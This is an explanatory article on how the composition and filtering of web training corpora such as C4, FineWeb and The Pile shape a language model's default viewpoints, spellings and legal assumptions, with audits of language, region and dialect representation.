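# How the makeup of a language model's training text shapes its default values and viewpoint

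## How a body of training text becomes a model's default view

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers a question one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It learns to do this from a corpus, the collection of text its developers train it on. The largest corpora contain many trillions of tokens, many of them from public web pages. Some countries, languages, topics and kinds of author supply far more of this text than others. This imbalance matters because users often ask about a tax rule, a family quarrel or a disputed law without saying whose point of view they want, and the model's answer then depends a good deal on the text it learned from.

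### From web pages to an assistant

During pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model receives the opening of a document and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more likely, and repeats this across the whole corpus.

The penalty for each forecast is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. Suppose a phrase occurs 100 times in the corpus, followed by one word 70 times and another 30 times. If the model gives the first word probability p, its average penalty is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is smallest when p = 0.7. The best forecaster of a corpus therefore reproduces the corpus's proportions. Few long phrases recur exactly, so real models generalise from similar passages and match the proportions only roughly. The same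 penalty applies to text on every subject, so a model also learns roughly how often the corpus expresses each opinion on a topic such as divorce.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains in *The persona selection model* that a program has to reproduce the characters in dialogue and stories, real and fictional, to predict the text accurately. For instance, a model needs some representation of each participant's aims and writing style to continue a forum thread.

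Researchers call the result of pretraining a base model. It has had no training as an assistant, but it can serve as a rudimentary one. If a developer gives it a transcript in which a user questions a helpful assistant, the most likely continuation is a helpful reply. In the later stages, called post-training, developers turn the base model into a proper assistant using example answers and judgements of which of two answers is better. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that these stages also change the balance among the viewpoints the model has learned, and can turn a slight majority in those judgements into a strong preference.

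### The corpora

Most of the public corpora that researchers study draw on the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008 and offers them for free. It publishes a new crawl about once a month and puts the August 2026 crawl at 2.14 billion pages. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 found that at least 64% were trained on filtered versions of the archive.

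Google made C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, in 2019 by filtering a single Common Crawl snapshot. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, count about 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens in it. RefinedWeb, which the Technology Innovation Institute made for its Falcon models in 2023, is a larger set of web pages with duplicates removed, containing 968 million documents and 600 billion tokens. The Pile draws less on web scraping. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, compiled 825 GiB of English text from 22 sources, including medical papers, court opinions, computer code, books and film subtitles. Dolma, from the research institute AI2, holds 3 trillion tokens from web pages, code, academic papers, forums and social media. FineWeb, from the company Hugging Face, holds 15 trillion tokens of English filtered from 96 Common Crawl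 snapshots.

Two further corpora serve languages other than English. *CulturaX* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) merged and cleaned two older multilingual collections, producing 6.3 trillion tokens in 167 languages, more than half of them not in English. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) took the roughly 60% of crawled documents that had failed FineWeb's test for English and processed them into 5 billion documents covering more than 1,000 languages.

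### Three kinds of default

A default value is the position a model takes when the prompt names no perspective, person or place. Dierking and colleagues define default behaviour similarly and distinguish it from steerability, which is how well a model adopts a perspective when told to. For example, a model might suggest a recipe with meat, then switch at once when told the user is vegan. This model has a default and is also steerable, but measuring one of these properties gives little information about the other.

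Some defaults are moral judgements about what a person ought to do. Dierking and colleagues tested these with questions that each describe an everyday decision with two reasonable courses of action, one fitting, for example, an individualist outlook and the other a collectivist one. Other defaults are political stances, meaning support for or opposition to a policy such as rent control or a carbon tax. Researchers can ask a model about either kind directly, often with questions from opinion surveys.

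Background assumptions are harder to catch because an answer relies on them without stating them. They include whose law applies, which days are holidays, who counts as family, and how to spell "colour". *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how models handle requests for information, includes a checklist for such assumptions. If the question named no country, an answer loses its mark for treating an American regulator as the authority, giving dollar amounts as universal norms, or applying at-will employment (the American rule that an employer may usually dismiss a worker without giving a reason) as though it held everywhere. The answer keeps its mark if it warns prominently that the information is specific to the United States.

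Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, measured which country's laws chatbots assume by default. They wrote 60 short prompts on topics such as unemployment insurance and freedom of expression, and removed every clue to a country. They then gave the prompts to seven American and Chinese models in English and Mandarin, under three sets of instructions, and collected 2,520 answers. With no added instruction, the American models used US rules for 29.2% of the English prompts and China's rules for 42.9% of the Mandarin ones. Most of the other answers compared several countries or stayed general. A default can therefore be non-committal, and any count of defaults has to include such answers.

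Spelling and vocabulary can be compared more closely between training text and model. Nayeem and Rafiei collected 1,813 pairs of matching American and British forms and looked for them in six pretraining corpora. American forms were more common in all six; among spellings, their share was 75% in C4 and 77% in both RefinedWeb and a sample of Dolma. They then asked ten models general-knowledge questions and classified each answer by comparing its short runs of words with American and British books. When the prompt asked only for English, 79% of GPT-4o's answers to the more formal set of questions were classified as American. The 79% and 77% figures are close partly by luck, since they measure different things and OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's corpus. The shared lean toward American English is therefore better evidence of a link than the similar percentages.

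### An answer as a weighted sum

How does a corpus full of conflicting voices yield one position? The usual account treats each answer as a mixture. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) modelled the writing of a document in two steps: a draw from a pool of hidden "concepts", then a draw of the words, given that concept. A model trained on such documents has to infer from the prompt which concept is in play. *PICLe* (2024) put personas, or types of speaker, in the place of concepts. With kinds of source in that place, the sum reads:

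P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(source | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, source)

The probability of an answer is a sum over the kinds of source. Each term is the probability, given the prompt, that the text comes from that kind of source, multiplied by the probability that text from that source would continue with the answer.

By Bayes' rule, a source's weight is proportional to its share of the corpus times the chance that a document from it would contain the prompt. If the prompt is equally likely to come from any source, the weights equal the corpus shares. But a prompt can look neutral and still be more likely to come from some sources than others. Wang and Suresh suggest that an English phrase such as "income tax" may occur so often beside American agencies and statutes that the phrase itself points to the United States.

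An invented example shows what follows. Imagine a corpus with three sources and the question whether shops should open on Sundays. The prompt mentions no country, and the weights are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. Text from the largest source answers yes with probability 0.7, text from the middle one with probability 0.5, and text from the smallest with probability 0.2. The chance of a yes is

0.60 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.42 + 0.125 + 0.03 = 0.575

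or 57.5%. A model that picked its answers in exactly these proportions would disagree with itself all day. But developers often set a model to favour its likeliest answer, and if it always gives that answer, 57.5% becomes 100%. Milder settings go most of the way. A number called the temperature controls how strongly the choice leans towards the likeliest token, and at a temperature of 0.1, which Wang and Suresh used in their tests, a one-word answer with a 57.5% chance would appear about 95% of the time.

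If the prompt instead names the country of the smallest source, the weights might become 0.05 for the largest source, 0.05 for the middle one and 0.90 for the smallest. The probability of yes then falls to 0.035 + 0.025 + 0.18 = 0.24, or 24%, and a model that always gives its most likely answer switches from always answering yes to always answering no, without any change to the model itself. Bayes' rule gives these weights if such a prompt is 72 times as likely in text from the smallest source as in text from the largest, and 30 times as likely as in text from the middle one. One would expect roughly these ratios for a country's name in its own newspapers.

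A model trained on text by millions of authors can reproduce many viewpoints and still have a default one. In the example, the model retains the minority's answer, and a single word in the prompt brings it back. Without that word the model is not neutral, because the weights must add up to one and the source with the most relevant text gets the largest weight. Choosing the likeliest answer then hides how narrow the margin was, so a user who asks the bare question sees a firm yes and cannot tell it from unanimity. People sometimes object that such a model has no view of its own, and they are right in one respect, since a "view" here is a regularity in the model's output and need not involve anything like conviction.

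Real systems show both halves of the pattern. When Wang and Suresh instructed their seven models to give only one answer, the models rarely compared countries, and 74.5% of the replies to English prompts used US rules while 53.3% of the replies to Mandarin prompts used China's. The three Chinese models used US rules in 81.1% of their single answers to English prompts, which is above the average. Naming a place also changes the result, though less cleanly than in the arithmetic. In Nayeem and Rafiei's test, asking for British English reduced the American share of GPT-4o's answers from 79% to 45%, so almost half were still American. Neither study isolates the cause. Wang and Suresh list post-training feedback, the wording of their translations and hidden adjustments by the companies as possible explanations other than the pretraining text.

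*Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) uses the sum to explain why a loaded question gets a loaded answer, but treats it as a conceptual decomposition and does not claim that the model contains such parts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) writes a similar sum, over cues in the prompt and the tasks they suggest, and also calls it an abstraction. There is some evidence of a physical counterpart. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes a test in which a pretrained model received a growing series of first-person statements typical of one persona, such as an agreeable person or one with an interest in science. The researchers expressed the model's internal state as a combination of three persona directions, with coefficients that add up to one. By the end of the series, the coefficient on the matching persona had risen to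 0.96 on average, as a weight in a mixture should. But the three personas were the most distinct of the five measured. The test also could not show whether the coefficients move as Bayes' rule requires, because nobody knows the starting weights of a model trained on ordinary text. The mixture is most useful for keeping track of influences, and its predictions need checking case by case.

### Frequency in text and frequency of belief

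Even a model that matched its corpus perfectly would not match the distribution of opinion in any population, because some people write more of the corpus than others. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, stress that an active minority of users writes most of the internet, and that these users come disproportionately from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They also stress that Common Crawl is not a random sample of the internet. Its software gives priority to pages near the well-linked core of the web, so a page that few others link to is less likely to be included.

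The makers of a corpus then adjust the proportions again. In The Pile, filtered web pages account for 27.5% of the raw text, but Gao and colleagues included them only once per pass and repeated the sources they considered better. Medical papers from the PubMed Central archive appear twice, which raises their share from 10.9% of the raw text to 14.4% of the training text. English Wikipedia appears three times, which doubles its share to 1.5%. There may be good reasons for these editorial choices, but they don't take into account how many people hold a view. Accidental repetition has a similar effect. Ziems and colleagues report that over half the documents in several popular mixed corpora, including The Pile, have at least one duplicate, so a widely copied article can count many times.

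How often text mentions something can differ from how often it happens, a gap researchers call reporting bias. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives two examples. Few people mention that grass is green because it usually is, and plane crashes get far more news coverage than motorcycle crashes, even though motorcycle crashes may well be more common. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) attributes the bias to conversational norms. Because speakers share a great deal of knowledge, they leave out the trivial and report the extraordinary.

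Models can partly correct for reporting bias, the mismatch between how often things are written about and how common they are. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked language models for the typical colours of objects. Earlier studies had found that small models exaggerate reporting bias, but the results for very large ones such as PaLM and GPT-3 suggested that they overcome certain types of it. It is doubtful how far this carries over to values. Many scattered passages give evidence of the colour of grass, but a model could learn what share of people approve of Sunday trading only from text that reports it, such as a poll. The amount written about a view may be a poor guide to how many people hold it, since a conviction that a whole community shares may need no defence in print, while a quarrel among columnists can fill thousands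 of pages. Background assumptions are a partial exception because they can show in text even when nobody is arguing about them. An author who writes the word "colour", for example, has to choose a spelling.

Tracing a default value back to the training text therefore takes several steps in a particular order. Researchers first audit the corpus, systematically counting what it contains, who wrote it, and what the filters removed. They separately measure the model's defaults in more than one language and compare them with the audit. A resemblance doesn't establish that the text caused the defaults, so researchers next test for cause by tracing how particular documents influence the model's answers and by training the same model on different text. Where a company keeps its corpus secret, outsiders have to infer what they can from the model's behaviour. Researchers then examine how much post-training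 preserves or overturns the defaults, and finally change the mix of training text to see which defaults change.

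## Finding out who wrote the text

Web pages seldom state their author's nationality, age or sex. An auditor has to infer these mainly from the language of the text, the web address, the server's location and the settings in the page's code, which often point to different places. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an Egyptian recipe in Arabic on a .com site, delivered through a French network, with a code setting that declares an Egyptian audience. Neither the server's location nor the declared audience reveals where the author lives or what views the author holds. An audit of "where the text comes from" may therefore be counting servers, authors or readers, and a country's share can change many times over depending on which is counted.

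### Language shares

The best-known figures for English's share of training text are old. Nayeem and Rafiei quote 92.65% of the finished training set for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and 89.7% for Meta's Llama 2, from 2023. The crawled web is far more mixed, as *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) shows by comparing languages' shares of Common Crawl's pages with their shares of the world's speakers. The last column below divides the share of pages by the share of speakers.

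| Language | Common Crawl pages (%) | World's speakers (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1 | 18.5 | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| German | 5.7 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Japanese | 5.6 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Chinese | 5.6 | 14.3 | 0.4 |
| French | 4.4 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

The archive has by far the most pages in English, but German and Japanese have more per speaker. Arabic has the fewest per speaker, about one-thirteenth as many as English.

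The 42.1% depends on Common Crawl's rule of counting only the first language reported for each page. Its detection program, Compact Language Detector 2 (CLD2), can report up to three. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in the August 2026 crawl, 35.9% of pages had English as their only language, 25.0% had English alongside another language, 37.3% had no English, and the remainder had no recorded language. The English share is therefore about 36% if only pages entirely in English count, or 61% if pages that also contain another language are included.

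Estimates for the web as a whole vary even more. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, which counts sites rather than pages, puts English at 49.5% in mid-August 2026. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism*, from an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet, puts English at only 20.08% of all web pages and Chinese at 19.04%. Among the million most visited sites, its figure for Chinese drops to 2.77%, while its figure for English hardly changes. The crawl matters more than the web for a model's defaults, because the model learns only from what the crawler collected. But if OBDILCI's estimate is roughly right, the 5.6% for Chinese reflects the crawler's reach more than how much people write in Chinese. Common Crawl itself says that its data "has always been biased towards English content".

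Developers who turn the archive into a corpus can restore much of the old imbalance toward English. FineWeb and FineWeb2 together hold 30.9 billion documents, and roughly 84% of them are in English, even though most crawled documents had failed FineWeb's test for English. Part of the difference comes from how the makers removed duplicates. They removed English duplicates only within each crawl but removed duplicates in other languages across all crawls, so an English page that appears in many crawls can count many times. English makes up a smaller share of news. *Infini-News* (2026) indexes 1.36 billion articles that Common Crawl collected between August 2016 and April 2026, and two language detectors classify 37.3% and 38.4% of them as English.

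That gap of one point amounts to 14.5 million articles, but it makes little difference for English. For smaller languages, detector errors can make a count badly wrong. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) asked more than eighty volunteers, mostly native speakers, to label web text by hand, then tested eight detectors on the resulting 373,230 lines in 109 languages. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a language's lines that the detector finds with the share of its labels for that language that are correct. A perfect detector scores 100. CLD2 averaged 79.3 on the languages it covers, and 49.5 if every language it cannot recognise counts as zero. GlotLID, the detector behind FineWeb2, averaged 68.6 on the languages it covers, compared with 96.5 on a standard test of clean, professionally translated text.

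The volunteers disagreed on only 2.3% of the lines that more than one person had labelled, after allowing for stray scraps of English, and most of the conflicts were between varieties of Arabic. Ambiguous text therefore explains few of the detectors' errors. Their real accuracy may be even lower than measured, because the researchers had to use existing detectors to find text to label, so volunteers never saw pages that no detector recognises. For many small languages, the only text available to train a detector is religious, and GlotLID tends to pick out religious pages when it is used to search the web. A corpus in such a language can therefore be much more religious than what its speakers usually write.

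Even a small error rate can also distort the counts for rare languages. A monthly crawl contains about 900 million pages in English. If a detector mistook one in 10,000 of them for a particular small language, it would add 90,000 false pages, which could easily outnumber the genuine ones. Language shares are therefore reliable for the dozen or so biggest languages but become unreliable for the smallest.

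### Servers and web addresses

Language alone is a weak guide to the country a text comes from, especially for English, Spanish and Arabic. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, an early attempt to do better, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) looked up the server locations of 175,000 random pages from C4. About 90,000 pages (51.3% of the sample) were in the United States, compared with about 3,000 in India (3.4% of the American count), 90 in the Philippines (0.1%), 50 in Pakistan (0.06%) and 30 in Nigeria (0.03%). All four other countries have tens of millions of English speakers. The sample describes C4 after filtering, which included a blocklist that removed text by and about minorities more often than other text.

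This audit counts a Nigerian newspaper as American if it rents space in an American data centre. A large site may also keep copies around the world, and the lookup can return whichever copy is closest. The actual Nigerian share is almost certainly higher than 30 pages in 175,000, but how much higher can't be worked out from server locations. Author and server can also be in different countries on Google's patent site, which has the most text of any website in C4 and translates foreign patents into English by machine. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, though some applicants may have supplied their own translations. For a typical Japanese patent, an engineer in Japan wrote the original, software translated it, and an American company serves the page.

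Dunn and Adams (2020), in *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora*, used the ending of the web address to infer where text came from, assuming, for example, that someone in Canada wrote the text on a .ca site. They started with 81.5 billion Common Crawl pages from 2014 to 2017, discarded those with .com and other endings that belong to no country, and kept 16.65 billion words from 166 countries. South Asia had 23.3% of the world's people but 2.7% of the words, and Sub-Saharan Africa had 10.1% of the people but 2.6% of the words. Eastern Europe had 2.4% of the people and 27.4% of the words.

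They then measured how closely each country's word count followed its population. The correlation was 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect match. It rose to 0.49 when they adjusted population for internet access and fell to 0.28 when they adjusted it for income. Even a correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation among countries (0.49² = 0.24). As a check, they collected a billion tweets from around 10,000 cities. The amount of Twitter text per country was almost unrelated to the amount of web text (0.05), and it followed population best when they adjusted for income (0.60). Adding social media to a corpus of web pages therefore brings in text from a different set of countries, and quite possibly from richer people within them.

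The method undercounts North America, which had 4.8% of the people but only 1.4% of the words in its results. Americans rarely use the .us ending, so discarding .com sites discards most of what they write. Judged by server location instead, the United States alone supplied half of C4. Common Crawl's own statistics have the same problem. In its 2026 crawls up to March, 45.0% of pages were on .com or .net sites, 29.7% had European endings, 8.9% Asian, 1.6% North American and 0.6% African.

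European endings made up 22.8% of pages in 2012, 6.0% in 2013, 4.7% in 2015 and 28.0% in 2019. European writing cannot have collapsed in a single year, so most of that movement must come from changes in which pages Common Crawl visited. A model trained on a 2015 crawl therefore learned from quite different parts of the world than one trained on a 2019 crawl.

### Region labels for 30.9 billion documents

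*FineWeb-CLaR*, from September 2026, applies several kinds of evidence to every document in FineWeb and FineWeb2. Al Ghussin and colleagues first built a lookup table of 1,335,000 address patterns from a sample of Common Crawl records going back to 2008. Each record adds a weighted vote for a country. The vote counts 3.0 if the country ending, the language tag in the page's code and the server's language header all agree, 2.0 if the ending is the only evidence, and 1.5 if the only evidence is a hint such as "uk" in the path. A pattern has high confidence if its leading country has at least 20 weighted votes, at least 90% of the total, and support from three or more crawls.

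A program then checks each document's address against a fixed list of signals, without reading the text, and stops at the first signal that gives an answer.

| Order | Signal in the address | Documents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An explicit country setting | 0.05 |
| 2 | Lookup table: site name plus first part of the path, such as a multinational's British section | 0.72 |
| 3 | Lookup table: full site name | 11.19 |
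| 4 | Lookup table: registered domain | 3.06 |
| 5 | A country hint elsewhere in the address | 1.11 |
| 6 | The country ending alone | 9.49 |
| – | No signal | 74.39 |

The last step ignores country-code domain endings that companies have adopted as brands, such as Anguilla's .ai. Without this exception, much of the technology industry would be recorded as based in Anguilla.

The program found a region for 25.6% of documents, and only 7.7% have a high-confidence label. Regions are missing most often in English, where the country matters most for tracing American or British assumptions. An earlier version of the collection paired all of FineWeb2 with a small sample of FineWeb, and 57.2% of its documents had a region. The full release adds about 25.7 billion English documents, and comparing the two versions shows that only about 19% of these have a region. The largest labelled group is British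 English, with 1.33 billion documents, although American spellings outnumber British ones about three to one in comparable web corpora. British sites use .uk, while American sites mostly use .com, which doesn't identify a country, so taking the labels at face value would overstate Britain's share.

The researchers had no correct answers to check against, so they compared the labels with two other indicators on 1,000 addresses from each level of confidence. High-confidence labels matched the country of the server in 21.9% of cases and the locale declared in the page's code in 41.4%. For low-confidence labels, the figures were 17.1% and 9.6%. All three indicators matched for only 9.1% of the high-confidence addresses. Al Ghussin and colleagues interpret a three-way disagreement as a sign that the page is ambiguous, and such disagreements become more common as confidence falls, rising from 14.4%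 to 22.6%. But the same pattern would appear if the low-confidence labels were wrong more often. The declared locale is also not an entirely separate check, because the language tag in the page's code contributed votes to the lookup table. The labels are reasonable for comparing large groups of documents, but not for telling where any one document comes from.

Among the labelled documents, some world regions have over 100 times as much text as others. Mislabelling alone could hardly produce a gap that wide, but the three quarters of documents without a label might narrow or widen it.

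Raw counts also make a place's text look more varied than it is. The researchers divided the labelled text into locales, meaning a language in a particular region, such as Arabic in Egypt, and examined 5,954 that had enough documents. Half of these locales have text from 116 web domains or fewer. In 34% of them, a single domain supplies more than half of the documents. In 83 locales, all the documents come from one domain, typically a multilingual portal or a site that publishes machine translations in bulk. The text in such a locale may have the right language and country label but consist of one company's product descriptions. An auditor should therefore report the number of independent sites alongside the number of documents.

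The project also tried to record what the text is about, using 14 cultural categories such as knowledge, norms and morals, and dialects. Software grouped up to 10,000 documents per locale into topics and assigned each topic to a category. A language model then reviewed nearly all the assignments. When two people independently sorted 100 of the topics, their agreement was 0.25 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They settled on a common answer for 85 topics, and the software's final choice matched it only 22.4% of the time. More computing power will not solve this problem if careful readers cannot agree whether a topic belongs under "values" or "demographics", and the authors rightly call this part of their work exploratory.

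Comparisons between whole locales are more reliable, because the same noise affects both. The mix of categories in Indian English differs from the mix in American English by 0.071, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two random halves of a single locale's documents differ by less than 0.002 in 95% of cases. So the two bodies of English do differ, although the labels are too rough to show exactly how. Some of the difference may come from which kinds of site carry a country label.

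### How sampling hid the Caribbean

An earlier version of the same analysis seemed to find almost nothing about the Caribbean. The researchers divided the world into 19 regions and checked whether the corpus held at least 50 documents for each region in each of the 14 categories. The Caribbean fell short in every category, and no published test of cultural knowledge seemed to cover it either. When the researchers repeated the analysis on the full collection, all 266 combinations of region and category had at least 50 documents.

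The mistake arose because the earlier version, to save effort, had used all of FineWeb2 but only about one fiftieth of the English documents in FineWeb. Most online text from the Caribbean is in English, judging by web addresses. Using the full collection raised the region's count of English documents from 1.4 million to 66.5 million, while the count in its other main languages stayed at 3.6 million. The sampling had left out much less of the text from Central Asia, where 76% is in the region's own main languages.

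An auditor who samples languages at different rates has to scale the counts back up before comparing regions or applying a fixed minimum. Otherwise, places that use a language sampled at a lower rate will appear to have little or no text. The corrected result still has limits. French on the island of Saint-Martin has just 562 documents, and for 10 of the 14 categories it has neither enough text nor a test. The 66.5 million English documents were labeled by address, so a hotel's booking page for foreign tourists counts as much as a column in a Jamaican newspaper.

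### Wikipedia, Reddit links and books

For a few sources, surveys and catalogues provide more information about the people involved than web addresses can. Wikipedia is one of the best-represented sites in C4 and is in most mixed corpora. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) cites surveys in which only 8.8% to 15% of Wikipedia's editors were women or girls. The editors' locations are harder to work out. Nayeem and Rafiei found American forms in 73% of the spelling contrasts they counted in Wikipedia, but under the site's style guide, editors should keep whichever variety an article already uses, so an Indian editor working on an article in American English may well write "color".

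Reddit, a discussion site, has influenced training text less directly. To train GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three, and The Pile contains a larger collection made by the same rule. Reddit users chose these pages but did not necessarily write them. A page by a Kenyan economist, for example, gets in only if enough Reddit users vote for a post that links to it. Bender and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Reddit told investors that 48 million of its 101.7 million daily users were in the United States at the end of 2024.

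Books normally name their authors, but the makers of book corpora have seldom used that information. BookCorpus, an early and influential collection, consists of free self-published novels from one American website. Bandy and Vincent (2021), who documented it years after its release, found that only 7,185 of its 11,038 books were unique and that romance was heavily over-represented. Nayeem and Rafiei found that it used the American form in 87% of the spelling contrasts they counted, a higher share than in Wikipedia. "Books" in a list of training sources can therefore refer to the work of a narrow group of amateur novelists rather than the holdings of a library.

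AI writes or edits a growing part of the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that 32.8% of English-only pages in the August 2026 crawl contained AI-written or AI-edited text, compared with 17.0% of pages without English. A country label on such a page describes its publisher, but the wording, and perhaps some of the background assumptions, came from a model trained on an earlier corpus.

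Knowing the publisher helps identify whose views a text holds, and researchers looking for state media in a corpus also start from lists of publishers. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in paragraphs of C4 that mention Jewish or Arab people. Positive words made up 73.2% of the total near "Jewish" and 65.7% near "Arab", a gap of 7.5 points. The gap was 4.5 points in New York Times articles, and there was none in articles from Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster. Language detection would put both outlets in the same group. But the count measures which words appear near each other, not what the writers believe, because even a sympathetic report on a bombing is full of negative words.

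## What quality and safety filters remove

Little of the text a crawler collects ends up in a corpus. The Common Crawl snapshot behind C4 had 1.4 trillion tokens of English text, and Google's cleaning kept about a ninth of them. Developers clean text with filters, which are automatic rules or classifiers that select which documents to keep. Much of what they remove is spam, pornography or repeated boilerplate. But a filter that removes some people's writing more often than other people's adds a second skew to the one the crawl produced.

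### The filters in order

Cleaning usually starts with language detection. C4 kept only pages that the detector rated at least 99% likely to be English, while FineWeb, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), accepts a score of 0.65. This step favors text written in one language throughout, so a page that alternates between English and Chinese can fail.

C4's word blocklist removed every page containing a word from a public list of obscene terms. The list's makers had compiled it to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. Any page without a listed word passes this filter, whatever its subject.

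Some filters apply simple rules to the form of a page. Those used to build C4 removed lines that had fewer than three words or no closing punctuation, and pages with fewer than five sentences. DeepMind's rules for its Gopher model also check for repetition and stray symbols, and for the presence of common words such as "the" and "of". These rules are suited to running prose, so catalogues, poems and chat logs are more likely to be removed.

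The last filter is often a classifier, a small program that learns to recognise good text from examples. Developers choose the examples, and their choices differ a good deal.

| Classifier | Examples of good text |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users linked to |
| LLaMA | Pages that Wikipedia articles cite |
| DCLM, a large filtered web corpus | Answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and a set of instruction-following examples |
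| FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb | Pages that the language model Llama 3 70B rated as educational |

For FineWeb-Edu, Llama 3 scored 450,000 pages from 0 to 5, and a smaller model learned to imitate the scores. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that keeping only pages that score 3 or more removes about 92% of the text. The choice of scored examples therefore affects what is removed far more than the choice of words on a blocklist.

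### What the C4 blocklist removed

Dodge and colleagues measured the blocklist's effect by rebuilding C4 without it. Their version has 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens, compared with 365 million and 156 billion in C4. The blocklist removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. Removed documents averaged around 1,400 tokens and kept documents about 430, probably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word.

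The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The researchers also checked identity terms for gender, race, religion and sexual orientation, and found that the list was most likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation. In a small sample they read, 22% of the removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual. Most removals in the sample were therefore correct, but the list also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

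"Documenting Large Webtext Corpora" compared how much text in different dialects was removed by the blocklist used to filter the C4 dataset. It identified dialects using a model trained on 60 million American tweets and census data on race. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents that this model labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned English.

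The dialect labels are unreliable, however. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three native speakers of African American English to judge 1,054 texts from C4. The speakers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts to which the same model had assigned a 50% to 60% probability of being in it, but in just 23.0% of those it had scored above 90%. Many of the remaining texts in that top group were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The 42% is therefore a rate for text that shares vocabulary with Black Americans' tweets, and the rate for actual African American English could be higher or lower. The speakers' ratings also indicate that the blocklist removed many texts that stereotype Black Americans, as its makers would have wanted, although the speakers seldom agreed on which texts those were.

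### Comparing removed text with kept text

To test a filter, an auditor needs both the rejected and the kept documents, labeled in the same way. The auditor can then calculate the share of each group that the filter removed. The invented numbers below show how a filter might treat a pool of one million documents containing two dialects.

| | Dialect A | Dialect B |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 950,000 | 50,000 |
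| Removed | 57,000 | 20,000 |
| Removal rate | 6% | 40% |
| Kept | 893,000 | 30,000 |

The filter is 6.7 times as likely to remove a document in dialect B as one in dialect A, which reduces dialect B's share of the corpus from 5% to 3.3%. If a second filter removes the same fraction of each dialect's remaining documents, the share falls to 2.1%. Because 74% of the rejected documents are in dialect A, an auditor who looked only at those documents would be misled about which dialect is removed at a higher rate.

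The choice of denominator can also mislead. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters over sentences from a 2024 crawl. Among the sentences that at least one filter flagged, C4's word list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. These percentages show how much of the flagging the word list accounted for, but because they exclude sentences that passed all four filters, they don't show how much of the text about each group it would remove.

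In an earlier experiment, Stranisci and Hardmeier (*What Are They Filtering Out?*, 2025) found about 128,000 mentions of identifiable people in each of five Common Crawl samples and counted how many each filter removed. C4's word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. Both rates are low, and part of the gap comes from pornographic actors, the most frequently removed occupation among Western women.

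### The school newspapers

Classifiers are harder to audit than word lists because nobody can directly read what they have learned. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's filter from its published description. They trained it to distinguish 240 million words of Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages from 240 million words of Common Crawl. They then scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers, which can be linked to census and school records about the places they come from.

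The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, more urban and better educated areas. In a regression on 968 schools, average scores rose by one percentage point with any one of these changes, holding the others fixed:

- a 14-point rise in the urban share of the county's population
- a 17-point rise in the share of adults with a degree
- a doubling of home values
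- a quadrupling of the number of students

These effects are modest, and the factors in the regression together explain only 14% of the variation between schools. The newspapers were also not a random sample, since they all used the same website template.

Subject and style mattered more. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower. A first-person article about the school canteen is therefore at a disadvantage wherever it was written, and the regional differences may partly reflect what students in different places write about.

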